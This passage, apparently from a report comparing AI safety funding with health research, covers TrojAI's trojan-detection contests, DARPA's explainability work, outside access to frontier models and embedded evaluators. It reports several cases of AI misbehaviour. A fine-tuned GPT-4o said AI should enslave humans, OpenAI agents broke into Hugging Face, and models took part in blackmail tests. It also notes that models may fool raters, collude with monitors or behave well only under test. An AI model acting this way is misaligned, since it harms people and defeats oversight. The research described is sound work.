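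Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining detectors from one team, which supports IARPA's decision to fund several approaches at once. But the combinations did not always hold up on the holdout models.

False alarms were a persistent problem, and they revealed a weakness in the answer key, which recorded whether someone had planted a trojan rather than whether the model was safe to use. A clean model can learn a bad shortcut by accident, such as expecting a cow wherever there is grass, and an attacker may be able to exploit it much like a trojan. The testers called these flaws natural trojans, and tried to make clean models accurate and robust so that teams wouldn't mistake ordinary errors for planted ones. But a detector still lost points for flagging a clean model with an exploitable flaw, even though a buyer would want to know about the flaw.

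### Perfect scores that did not last

The clearest warning came from the April 2024 round on language models, where four teams had detectors with a ROC-AUC of 1.0 on a test of only 12 models. If six of those models had trojans, a detector that caught all six could still miss up to 39% of similar models with trojans, by the formula used earlier for test runs without a failure, since (1 − 0.39)⁶ is about 0.05.

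The round also seems to have been too easy. Its language models often completed the trigger phrase after seeing its first word, which revealed the trojan. The testers built later trojans differently.

The testers then checked the detectors on weaker trojans. To enter the official round, a trojaned model had to show the planted behaviour more than 95% of the time when the trigger appeared. Among the models they had made that fell short of this, the testers found 12 that were still good at ordinary tasks. A trojan that works only some of the time is still dangerous if many people use the model. On these 12 models, the results of the four detectors that had scored perfectly varied widely, and the worst did about as well as guessing.

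Twelve models are too few to measure precisely how much each detector got worse, but the differences between detectors matter because the official scores had made them look identical. Similarly, a diagnostic test tried out on very ill patients and healthy volunteers looks excellent until doctors use it on people with early or mild disease.

The question-answering round of August 2023 gave a more encouraging result. The official test included only models whose trojans scored above 0.75 for reliability. The testers also ran every detector submitted up to March 2024 on models with weaker trojans, most of which scored between 0.1 and 0.4. The median drop in ROC-AUC was less than 0.05, and detectors with high official scores did not consistently lose more than others.

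It is unclear why the two rounds differed so much. Teams had 120 training models for question answering and only 12 for the language-model round, so they may have learned more general signs of a trojan with question answering. The type of trojan also matters. In a separate experiment on the April 2024 models, the testers used simple detectors that read a model's internal activity, which averaged 0.998 on trojans they had built one way and 0.865 on trojans they had built another way. How the trojans were built mattered more than how reliably they worked.

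These checks took little effort, because the testers already had the weaker models and could run old detectors on them without asking the teams to do anything.

### Removing a trojan

Teams made less progress on removing trojans than on finding them. A repair can be worse than useless if it damages the rest of the model, so the testers combined the two concerns in a measure called fidelity:

fidelity = share of the trojan's success rate removed × share of the model's ability kept

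If a repair cuts the trojan's success rate from 100% to 40%, and the model's score on a general knowledge test falls from 60% to 54%, the repair's fidelity score is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. A perfect repair would score 1. In a snapshot of the leaderboard for the October 2024 language-model round, the best entry scored 0.52, only slightly ahead of an entry with the name of NIST's own example program, which scored 0.45.

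Fidelity is a sensible compromise, but a single number can hide a trade-off that users should make for themselves. A hospital might accept a much less capable model to remove a trojan completely, while a company sorting holiday photos might not. Reese and colleagues also warn that nobody can be certain a repaired model is clean.

### Language models and the limits of the programme

IARPA designed TrojAI when the best-known language models were far smaller than today's. OpenAI's GPT-2, announced in the same month as the programme, had 1.5 billion parameters. TrojAI's detectors needed to inspect a model's weights, so the programme could start work on large language models only after February 2023, when Meta released LLaMA, one of the first large models whose weights researchers could get. The first language-model round followed 14 months later. The timing of this government research therefore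 depended on a company's decision to release its weights.

TrojAI adapted to this change more smoothly than ARIA did to its own. Each round had its own models and test, so the testers could add a new kind of AI without rewriting the programme's goal. Jeffrey Alstott managed the programme in 2020 and Kristopher Reese at the end, but the hidden tests continued.

TrojAI still finished far behind the frontier. Reese and colleagues list frontier models, reasoning models and AI agents among the areas it did not cover or covered only in part. They give seven billion parameters as an example of where the larger models begin, although TrojAI's own models had up to nine billion. The programme also left out audio and speech. These gaps matter more now that companies use agents to run code and operate other software, because a trojan in an agent could do much more than give a wrong answer.

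Reese and colleagues think TrojAI achieved its core objectives, but they also call large language models a security crisis that makes traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible". Both judgements can be right. TrojAI's first objective was to develop ways of detecting trojans, and it did so for many kinds of smaller model. But IARPA promised in its 2024 fact sheet quick and robust software for checking AI before use, and TrojAI did not deliver that for the systems people now most want to check.

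The programme's published models and results may prove more valuable than any one detector. The testers published training models for each round, and researchers outside the programme have used them to develop new methods. AFCEA's *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves ‘Massive Scientific Impact’* reported the programme manager's view that TrojAI was already influencing science before it ended. The final report is more modest, and states that the programme engaged outside researchers less than hoped. It also records where the detectors failed, which would be much harder to know if each team had tested its own.

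### Scoring an explanation

Success was harder to measure in DARPA's Explainable AI programme, which began in May 2017 and was due to last four years. The programme funded ways for AI systems to explain their decisions to their users, such as an intelligence analyst deciding whether to follow up a computer's recommendation. A tester can know in advance whether a model has a trojan, but has no equivalent set of correct answers for judging whether an explanation is good.

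In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019), Gunning and Aha argued that the only real test of explanations was whether they helped people. They proposed that users rate how clear and useful the explanations were. Experimenters would measure whether users understood the system, for example by asking them to predict what it would do next, and whether they did their tasks better and trusted the system when they should. To see what the explanations contributed, experimenters would compare people who received full explanations with people who received partial ones or none, and with people using an ordinary system that couldn't explain itself.

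The design carefully uses different measures to protect against different mistakes. People may rate an explanation as clear even when it is false, so ratings alone would be a poor surrogate. Asking people to predict the system's behaviour is a better check, because a convincing but false explanation should lead to wrong predictions.

The results were harder to compare than TrojAI's. The Naval Research Laboratory, the programme's independent evaluator, prepared a framework for the first phase with help from a team of psychologists. But each of the 11 development teams chose its own test problem, trained its own system and ran its own experiments with users. A high score could reflect good explanations or an easy problem.

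*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) reviews the work of a team led by the company Charles River Analytics. The team first trained an AI agent to play Amidar, an old video game in which the player moves around a board and avoids enemies. The agent played well and seemed to dodge its enemies cleverly. The researchers wanted to explain its moves by finding out what would have changed them, such as whether it would still have turned west if no enemy had been there.

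They couldn't get sensible explanations, and after a lot of debugging they began to suspect the agent. When they removed enemies, moved the player or marked parts of the board as already visited, the agent's score collapsed. It had memorised good moves for familiar situations and had no general strategy to explain. Other training methods had similar problems, although some coped better with new situations. This was a useful discovery about the agent, but measuring how much users liked the explanations would not have revealed it.

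The team then moved to the strategy game StarCraft II, where people could choose when to let an AI helper take control. The team's first version was too complicated for people with no background in AI, who had only about an hour to learn how the helper behaved. For the final study, the researchers recruited people who had played StarCraft II for 50 to 100 hours. Many arrived with firm but wrong ideas about how the helper would act, probably because they were used to the computer opponents in commercial games.

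In this study, players understood better when the helper would do well or badly after receiving explanations, and they also played better. They did not improve significantly without explanations. This is decent evidence that explanations can help, but the researchers designed the game, trained the helper, built the explanations, and simplified the task after their first attempt went badly. It is hard to know how much of the benefit would remain with a stronger AI or a more complicated job.

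Researchers still disagree about how to do such studies. *Explainability in Focus*, the report of a seminar at the German computer science centre Dagstuhl, includes a talk by Simone Stumpf of the University of Glasgow called "Why are so many studies measuring XAI wrong?", where XAI means explainable AI. Even with an agreed method, the tests would be slow, because checking whether the StarCraft explanations worked for a new helper would mean recruiting new players.

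## Can outside researchers get at the models they need to study?

TrojAI's testers built the models they tested, so no company could refuse them access, although their work on language models had to wait until Meta released LLaMA. Most of AI safety funders' questions are about frontier models, and the companies that own those models decide who may study them. Health funders usually have an advantage because governments and charities have spent decades building resources that other scientists can use.

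### What a health programme can draw on

Biologists have deposited protein structures in the Protein Data Bank since 1971 and genetic sequences in GenBank since 1982, and anyone can download them for free. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold, its program for predicting protein shapes, on the Protein Data Bank, so AI's best-known contribution to biology depends on public data.

UK Biobank holds blood samples, scans and health records from about 500,000 volunteers, and researchers in any country can apply to use them for a fee. A team that suspects a protein predicts a disease can look for it in blood that volunteers gave years ago, then see who has since fallen ill. An AI safety researcher would need years of records of what AI agents did in real use to do the same, and companies hold those records.

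Health researchers can also use hospitals that already work together. Britain's RECOVERY trial of COVID-19 treatments began in March 2020 and enrolled more than 11,000 patients at about 175 hospitals. By June it had shown that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third.

Regulators can also demand data. A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States has to give the FDA the records of individual trial patients, and FDA statisticians can rerun the company's analysis.

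Health research is less open than this list suggests. Drug companies own their compounds, so an academic who wants to test an unapproved drug needs the maker to supply it. They also own the trial data, and a regulator that has seen the data doesn't necessarily publish it. When governments were stockpiling the flu drug Tamiflu, Cochrane's reviewers asked its maker, Roche, for the full trial reports in 2009 and received them only in 2013, after waiting longer than a Wellcome Leap programme lasts. Their review the following year found that the drug shortened adults' symptoms by less than a day, and found no good evidence that it kept people out of hospital.

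Public money has become less dependable too. In 2025 the Trump administration cancelled thousands of grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of medical research. A study in JAMA Internal Medicine found that 383 clinical trials, with more than 74,000 participants, lost NIH funding between February and August of that year. The administration then asked Congress to cut the agency's 2026 budget from about $47 billion to $27.5 billion. Congress instead approved about $48.7 billion, but this came too late for trials that had already stopped recruiting.

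### What each level of access allows

A researcher can have more or less access to an AI model, and each level opens up different research.

| Access | What the researcher can do | A question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Send requests and read the replies | How often does the model help with a harmful request? |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model further on chosen examples | Can a little extra training undo its safeguards? |
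| Internal activations | Record and change the numbers the model computes as it works | Does the model represent a test differently from real use? |
| Weights | Copy, run, alter and retrain the model | Does it contain a trojan, and can a repair remove it? |
| Training data and checkpoints (copies saved during training) | Follow a behaviour back to what taught it | Did training reward the model for deceiving people? |

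Outside researchers can do a lot of useful work through the public interface, including most of the benchmarks and blackmail tests. But a company can change or withdraw a model during a study, and companies often show users only a summary of a model's reasoning.

Outside researchers have made at least one important and surprising discovery through fine-tuning. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, which required no special permission, to train GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, and sometimes declared that AI should enslave humans. The researchers couldn't look inside GPT-4o to see what had changed, but they repeated the experiment on open-weight models, which others could examine internally.

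Few developers release their training data, even among those that publish weights. One exception is the Allen Institute for AI, a US non-profit, which publishes the data, code and checkpoints for its OLMo models. These models are much weaker than frontier models, but researchers can use them to study where a behaviour came from.

Even complete access to a model would not give researchers everything they need. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) notes that a model can do harm inside the company long before its release, and that many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. Apollo markets itself as an evaluator and so benefits from this argument, but the Hugging Face attack supports it. OpenAI's agents broke in during an internal test, so nobody examining a finished product could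 have caught it.

### Company access schemes before the pledges

For several years, companies have let selected outsiders test models before release. According to OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing*, the company has supported outside tests of early checkpoints since GPT-4. For GPT-5, it arranged assessments of deception, hacking, planning of laboratory work and the ability to work alone for long periods. OpenAI and Anthropic have also given academics free credit to query their models, which helps with cost but gives no extra access.

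These schemes cover a small share of the testing. Kumari reported in November 2026 that most of it still happens inside the companies (*As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*).

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how limited even privileged access can be. Two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit went to OpenAI's offices. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, reported in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that they had two days at first and six in total. There was too much material to read, so they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered much less reliable than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

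### The embedded-evaluator pledges

In September 2026 the heads of both companies promised much more access. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on every frontier company to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models as well as the finished products. Amodei committed Anthropic to this immediately, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

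Anthropic has carried out a good part of its pledge. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that it had started giving a METR team this access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, except for customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models. It also reports that Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require them to remove information in narrow categories, and that METR can object publicly without revealing what it removed.

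Only METR has these terms. Anthropic's other evaluators, including the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, have narrower access, and those in the lowest tier need Anthropic's approval to publish.

The first results came three weeks later in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which looked at how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it could help other developers move faster. METR disclosed this and listed what it could and couldn't discuss, which is more honest than a silent omission. The weak point of the arrangement is that readers still have to trust METR's judgement on the central question, and METR acknowledges that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible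 interpretations.

An auditor's bare verdict is useful when everyone knows which standard the auditor applied. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that AI safety has no settled methods for measuring whether a system might try to escape human control, so outsiders need the evidence itself. This seems right, and it means redactions do much more harm than they would in a financial audit. Anthropic also has good reason to worry about competitors, especially since evaluators may work for several companies. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, METR's embedded team can't share its work even with METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

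OpenAI has not carried out its pledge. On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, it announced four assessors, each with a narrow task.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | It can publish what employees say only if OpenAI attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently |
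| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | The scope is narrower than METR's own proposal for such assessments |
| Transluce, a non-profit lab | The quality of OpenAI's tests for deception and similar faults | It can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire, a company that studies models' internal workings | Training runs, to find and fix unwanted behaviour | The findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

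Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit starting in early December and states that the access "is not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce's staff can read the models' raw reasoning and many records from earlier training and tests. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any request for more access, but Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused. The full, unredacted findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

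With six people and four months, Apollo Research plans to check four claims that it set out in *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026): that training didn't reward models for undermining their developers, that strong tests find no tendency to do so, that models never tried to during internal use, and that monitors would notice the reasoning behind an attempt. An outsider with only the public interface could make some progress on the tests, but the other claims depend on records that only the developer has.

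The most damaging restriction is probably on conversations. Apollo's team must first tell OpenAI if it wants a substantive discussion with an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. An employee who wants to report a problem would be unwise to do it through the company's own approval process. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

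In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but notes that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which was the main job in Amodei's proposal. He also reports that OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers who had worked closely on the METR investigation, apparently over information shared with an outside safety partner. All three consider the new terms a retreat from Altman's pledge. They have an obvious grievance, but Transluce's own description of its access supports their main point.

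### Legal powers of inspection

A pledge of access depends on a company's continued goodwill, but European law no longer leaves access entirely to companies. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which include frontier models. Its AI Office can demand documents, test a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to the model, including its source code. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

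This is the closest thing in AI to the FDA's power over drug companies, but the differences are large. A drug company has to satisfy the FDA before it sells anything, while the AI Office can investigate a model already on sale. Lawyers also disagree about how far the Act reaches a model that a company uses only internally, and the Hugging Face agents came from such a model.

The powers also belong to officials, so independent researchers can't use them to study a model. The Commission could, however, hire a researcher as an expert. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, approved researchers can request data from the largest online platforms to study risks to society, but the AI Act has no equivalent for models.

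American states have concentrated on disclosure. A California law in force since January 2026 requires large developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents to the state and disclose how much they used outside evaluators. The law doesn't require them to give any evaluator access to their models. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, also concentrates on published safety plans and incident reports. These laws help researchers find out what a company promised, but not test whether it kept the promise.

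Courts may get further, because a lawsuit can force a company to hand over documents, though slowly and often under rules that keep them secret. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports the attorney general's claim that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control. No court has tested the claim, and the state may be defining loss of control broadly. But if even half of those incidents are real, outsiders have been working from a tiny part of the record, and incidents may be common enough to count after all.

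### Public computers for academics

Some access problems are shortages of computing power, which governments can fix with money. Since January 2024, the US National Science Foundation has run a pilot of a National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers time on government machines along with services that companies donate. In Britain, the government's AI Research Resource includes Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips.

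Isambard-AI is small beside the clusters of more than 100,000 chips on which companies train frontier models, but a lot of safety research needs far less computing power. In the study by Chen and colleagues, AI agents made 1,601 attempts to fix faults in small open-weight models, and each attempt took about 30 minutes of training on one chip. Isambard-AI could in principle supply the total, about 800 chip-hours, in under ten minutes. That total leaves out scoring and the computing used to run the agents. The agents ran on Claude, so part of the study still depended on a company.

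Larger open-weight models need more hardware. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, over 100 times as many as TrojAI's largest models. At one byte per parameter, one copy takes up about a terabyte of memory, so holding it would require at least 11 of Isambard-AI's 96-gigabyte chips. Few university laboratories own that much hardware.

The National Deep Inference Fabric, at Northeastern University in Boston, runs large open-weight models on shared machines and lets researchers elsewhere read and change a model's internal activations as it runs. It has $9 million from the National Science Foundation. It is a good example of public infrastructure that suits AI safety, because many teams can share one copy of a model. It can't provide this access to a model whose owner keeps the weights secret.

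### Can open-weight models stand in for frontier models?

If open-weight models were nearly as capable as frontier models, most of the access problem would disappear. Anyone can inspect open-weight models, nobody can revoke access to them, and a programme director could specify them in a contract without asking a company for permission.

Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models trail the best models of any kind by only about four months on its Capabilities Index. The leading score on that index rose 17 points in the 13 months between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. Four months of progress at that rate is about five points, which is less than the gap between o1 and GPT-5. The length of tasks that models can complete, as measured by METR, has recently doubled about every four months, so an open-weight model with the same lag would handle tasks about half as long as the best model can.

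Four months is also short compared with the time research takes. TrojAI held its first language-model round 14 months after LLaMA came out. A researcher who started a year-long project on a closed frontier model would probably see an open-weight model of similar ability released before the project ended.

The estimate may understate the gap, however, because developers of open-weight models may tune them more heavily to public benchmarks. Academics also often work on models far smaller than the best available ones, because they can't afford to run and retrain larger ones. Chen and colleagues' small models, for example, lagged the frontier by much more than four months. The lag could grow if the few companies that publish strong open-weight models stopped doing so.

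Open-weight models' lag behind frontier models matters more for some research questions than others, and it does little harm to research on methods. Researchers can test on an open-weight model whether a detector finds trojans, whether a training method reduces deception, or whether a model's internal activity differs between tests and real use. If the method works on several models of increasing ability, there is some reason to expect it to work on the next one. Researchers still need to check it on a frontier model, but that takes much less access than doing the whole project on one.

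A model that lags the frontier is a poor guide to abilities that appear there first. If a new ability to break into computers emerged in a closed model in January, researchers studying open-weight models might see it in May. By then the company would have been using its model for months, and anyone could download a model with the same ability. Research on how to respond would still be useful, but it would come too late to serve as a warning.

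Two models of similar ability can also behave very differently, because so much depends on how each company trains its model. In the blackmail tests, Mistral Large misbehaved far more often than o3-mini, and researchers could not have learned that o3-mini would do so well by testing open-weight models. Another company's weights also don't show researchers how a company's monitors and filters work or how its staff respond to an alarm.

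Outside researchers can gather some evidence about closed models without permission. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, interviewed 14 specialists in security, intelligence and AI and identified 12 kinds of trace that outsiders could monitor for signs of AI systems escaping control. The most practical method is to collect conversations that users post online, which the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has already used to document hundreds of incidents. Outsiders can also look for AI systems that make unexpected connections to other computers, though Bollinger and colleagues rate this as difficult without a regulator's help.

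These methods could catch failures that happen in public. But Bollinger and colleagues acknowledge that many of the most revealing records belong to companies and that nobody has validated their approach against a confirmed case. People also choose which conversations to post, so the collection can show that a failure occurs but not how often it occurs.

### When the company supplies the access and uses the results

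Companies can influence outside research without censoring it, because they choose whom to admit. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit, and that Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes. A month later, Anthropic published its terms, which protect METR's right to publish but don't stop Anthropic from ending the arrangement, whereas a bank can't expel a government examiner.

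Money creates similar problems. Transluce doesn't accept payment from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing. Goodfire is a business, and according to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying it for more than $5 billion, an offer Goodfire reportedly turned down. Goodfire's work may well be excellent, but the company looks more like a supplier to AI developers than an independent inspector of their models.

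Charities have much less money to offer than AI companies. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025) describes EleutherAI, a non-profit lab with a yearly budget under $3 million, whose staff could triple or quadruple their pay by joining a company. Its executive director, Stella Biderman, said that she didn't want the developers of a model "to control who can do what studies". But in a field this small, hardly anyone is free of ties to the companies. EleutherAI's own backers included the AI companies Hugging Face and Stability AI. The Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation that funds checks on the industry, bought a stake in Anthropic, hoping to hold it to its ethical commitments. The Alignment Project, a British-led fund for safety research, also takes company money.

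Donated computing is valuable but easy to withdraw. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its chips between customers, safety research and making its models more capable. In the model, extra computing for safety always takes chips from customers or capability research. Gan notes that OpenAI pledged in 2023 to spend 20% of the computing it had secured on aligning highly capable AI. Less than a year later, OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for that work.

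Company money doesn't rule out independent scrutiny. Fees from drug companies pay for roughly two-thirds of the FDA's work on human drugs. The fees attract criticism, but Congress sets the rules for them, and a company can't pick its reviewer or stop paying because it dislikes a decision. Philanthropy can't impose rules like these on AI companies, but it can pay evaluators' salaries and computing bills, which gives them one less reason to please the company they are examining. Bollinger and colleagues consider lasting funding from outside the industry the most useful single step.

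Even fully independent researchers need the companies to put their work into use, because only a frontier developer can apply a new training method to a frontier model. If In Utero's blood test works, hospitals and health ministries can buy it from whoever makes it. If a safety team finds a way to make models less deceptive and the developers decide that it slows their models down too much, nobody else can adopt it. But the small number of developers can also be an advantage. Uzima has to change what midwives do in clinics across several countries, and its funders have allowed ten years for it, while one company that adopts a safety method can apply it to every user of its next model.

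## Who decides what counts as success in AI safety?

A company that adopts a new safety method mostly judges for itself whether the method works, because no regulator approves safety methods as the FDA approves drugs. Charities that fund safety research have the same problem, and they also disagree about what the research should achieve. Health researchers disagree too, but their institutions can settle many of their disputes.

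### How health research settles the question

Since 1962, American law has required drug companies to show from well-controlled studies that a drug works before the FDA approves it. Companies usually discuss their endpoints with the agency before the main trials, and its decision binds everyone who wants to sell the drug. Regulators can still disagree. In July 2024, a year after the FDA fully approved the Alzheimer's drug lecanemab, the European Medicines Agency's expert committee recommended refusing it, because the small delay in decline didn't seem worth the risk of brain swelling and bleeding. In November 2024 the committee recommended approving it for patients with a lower genetic risk of those side effects. Both agencies relied mainly on the same trial, which researchers still argue about, but each had to reach a decision.

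Health researchers also have to commit in advance to a measure of success. Since 2005, leading medical journals have refused to publish a trial unless its researchers publicly registered it and its main endpoint by the time they enrolled the first patient. Anyone can then check whether they changed the endpoint after seeing the results. In 2015 Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined large trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with only two of the 25 later trials, which were all registered. Part of the drop may have other causes, such as improvements in standard care that made it harder for new treatments to show a benefit.

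Registration also works only if someone checks. Ben Goldacre's team at Oxford compared 67 trials in five leading journals with the researchers' original plans and found that only nine had reported their outcomes exactly as planned.

Regulators and registers help to show whether a treatment works, but not which disease a funder should choose. For that, health funders often use the disability-adjusted life year, or DALY, which Christopher Murray and Alan Lopez developed for a World Bank report in 1993. One DALY is the loss of one year of healthy life:

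DALYs = years of life lost to early death + (years lived with a condition × disability weight)

The disability weight runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death. Researchers set the weights mainly through surveys in which people read descriptions of two people in ill health and pick the healthier one. If a woman lives for ten years with a condition of weight 0.2 and then dies 30 years early, she loses 2 + 30 = 32 DALYs. Because the unit is the same for malaria and depression, a funder can compare the cost of preventing one DALY from each.

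Disability advocates have long objected to weights that rate a year with a disability as worth less than a year without one. Another long-standing objection is that the standard estimates of the world's disease burden leave out stillbirths. A baby's death adds nearly 90 DALYs to the total if it happens an hour after birth, but none if it happens an hour before. Counting the world's 1.9 million yearly stillbirths like newborn deaths would add about 170 million DALYs, roughly as many as the world loses to strokes.

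John Phillips and Joseph Millum argued in 2015 that a late-term fetus and a newborn are so similar that DALY estimates should include both. One reply is that a measure of a population's health covers only people who have been born, and another is that counting stillbirths could weaken women's reproductive rights. Because DALYs leave out stillbirths, a funder that ranked causes strictly by DALYs would give In Utero no credit for preventing one. Wellcome Leap and the Gates Foundation evidently disagree with that ranking, but anyone can at least see which measure they are departing from.

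### Present harms or loss of control?

AI researchers have no measure like the DALY for comparing one harm with another. AI ethics researchers mostly study harms that already happen, such as hiring software that ranks women lower or face recognition that leads police to the wrong person. AI safety researchers worry more about what very capable systems could do, especially if people lose control of them.

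Roytburg and Miller describe the main complaint on each side. Critics of AI safety, such as the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, argue that its focus on unlikely catastrophes takes money, talent and attention away from people AI is harming now. Engineers complain that people calling for justice or inclusion rarely specify what anyone should change in a model.

The median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%. Multiplied by eight billion people, that is about 30 million expected deaths, or 400,000 a year, which is somewhat fewer than malaria kills. The median AI expert's 3% gives about three million a year. Anyone who accepts this calculation should treat extinction as one of the world's larger problems even at the lower estimate, so the disagreement is less about the size of the estimate than about whether to trust such numbers at all. Critics can fairly reply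 that anybody could invent a disaster big enough to outrank real victims in the same way, and that no cases support the estimates, though researchers can't wait for cases of extinction.

A funder that closely copied health programmes would probably end up working on present harms, whatever it believed about the future, because it can count, for example, the people a hiring system wrongly rejects.

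Roytburg and Miller also measured how separate the two communities are. They gathered 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and kept the 6,442 that contained at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords and that a language model judged relevant. They labelled papers with only safety keywords pure safety (2,874), those with only ethics keywords pure ethics (2,959), and those with both mixed (609). They then linked co-authors, leaving out anyone with only one paper.

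Of the co-authorship links, 83.1% joined authors from the same community. Five or fewer co-authorship steps connected only 16.9% of the possible pairs of a safety author and an ethics author, compared with 21.5% when the researchers shuffled the labels at random. This is good evidence that the communities are separate, but not that they have no contact.

Their claim that a few people hold the two communities together is weaker. The best-connected 5% of authors lay on 88.1% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics, but the figure was still 86.4% when the labels were shuffled. Almost all of it therefore comes from the general shape of the network, in which a few people have very many co-authors. More than half of the authors with at least two papers (2,328 of 4,564) also had a mixed record.

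The study suggests that a funder who finds reviewers through its existing contacts will mostly hear from one community. It doesn't measure what anyone believes about priorities, and two groups can work apart without disagreeing, as heart surgeons and obstetricians do.

### Does success on today's models count?

Even researchers who agree on the harm disagree about whether success on current models counts as progress against it. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, a book chapter on charities and researchers concerned with extreme AI risks, Campos and Schiff trace this dispute to two groups.

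The first group formed around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000. Its members think that it is extremely difficult to give an AI system human values, and that AI will probably improve very suddenly at some point. A second group, including Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei and the philanthropist Holden Karnofsky, became influential from about 2015. They expected more gradual progress and thought the technical problems were easier.

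If progress is gradual, each generation of models is a reasonable test of the methods researchers will use on the next, but if it is sudden, a long record of success on weaker models may be little evidence that the methods will work on stronger ones. The two views lead to different strategies. Karnofsky has proposed developing language models until they can do safety research themselves, while Yudkowsky wants to stop advanced AI development until someone finds a technical solution.

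Open Philanthropy, the largest charitable funder in the field, took a middle position in a $40 million call for proposals early in 2025. Its *A Call for AI Safety Research* explains that many current techniques could fail later because most of them assume that an AI can't outwit the people overseeing it. A more capable model might trick the people who rate its answers, cooperate secretly with the AI monitoring it, or behave well in tests because it can tell that they offer no real chance to misbehave. Open Philanthropy still invited work on today's models, since researchers can deliberately produce misaligned ones in the laboratory and practise catching them. It also invited research on techniques that might keep working far beyond human level, while acknowledging that perhaps no existing technique would.

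The evidence so far is mixed. The training methods that Chen and colleagues' AI agents found carried over to larger models, while some TrojAI detectors failed on models much like those they were built for. Funders could collect more results like these and estimate what share of methods still work on each new generation of models. That would help with ordinary failures to carry over, but not with Yudkowsky's worry, because a model clever enough to fool its testers would appear to pass.

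A drug that works in mice may not work in people, so medical researchers test it on people, starting with small doses. AI researchers can't test a method on a model that doesn't exist yet, and once the model exists, the company that built it may already be using it.

### Does safety research speed up AI?

Some safety research may also make AI more capable, which many people in the field think increases the danger. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to produce the kind people prefer. Safety researchers, including Christiano, did much of the early work on it, and it later helped make ChatGPT useful enough to attract a huge audience. Christiano has argued that it had little effect on the overall pace of AI progress because others would have developed the method anyway. He also thinks holding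 it back would have led to faster and more abrupt progress later.

Worries like this have changed what organisations do. According to Campos and Schiff, Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the online forum LessWrong, closed one of its main programmes in 2023 because it couldn't tell whether the programme had done more to make AI safe or to speed up its development.

Critics of the $30 million grant that Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI in 2017 argue that it helped the company succeed and so sped up the whole field. Defenders, including the philanthropist Dustin Moskovitz, reply that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere, and that the grant may have given Open Philanthropy more influence over the company's attention to safety. Both arguments depend on what would have happened without the grant, which can't be estimated from a comparison group as it can in a drug trial.

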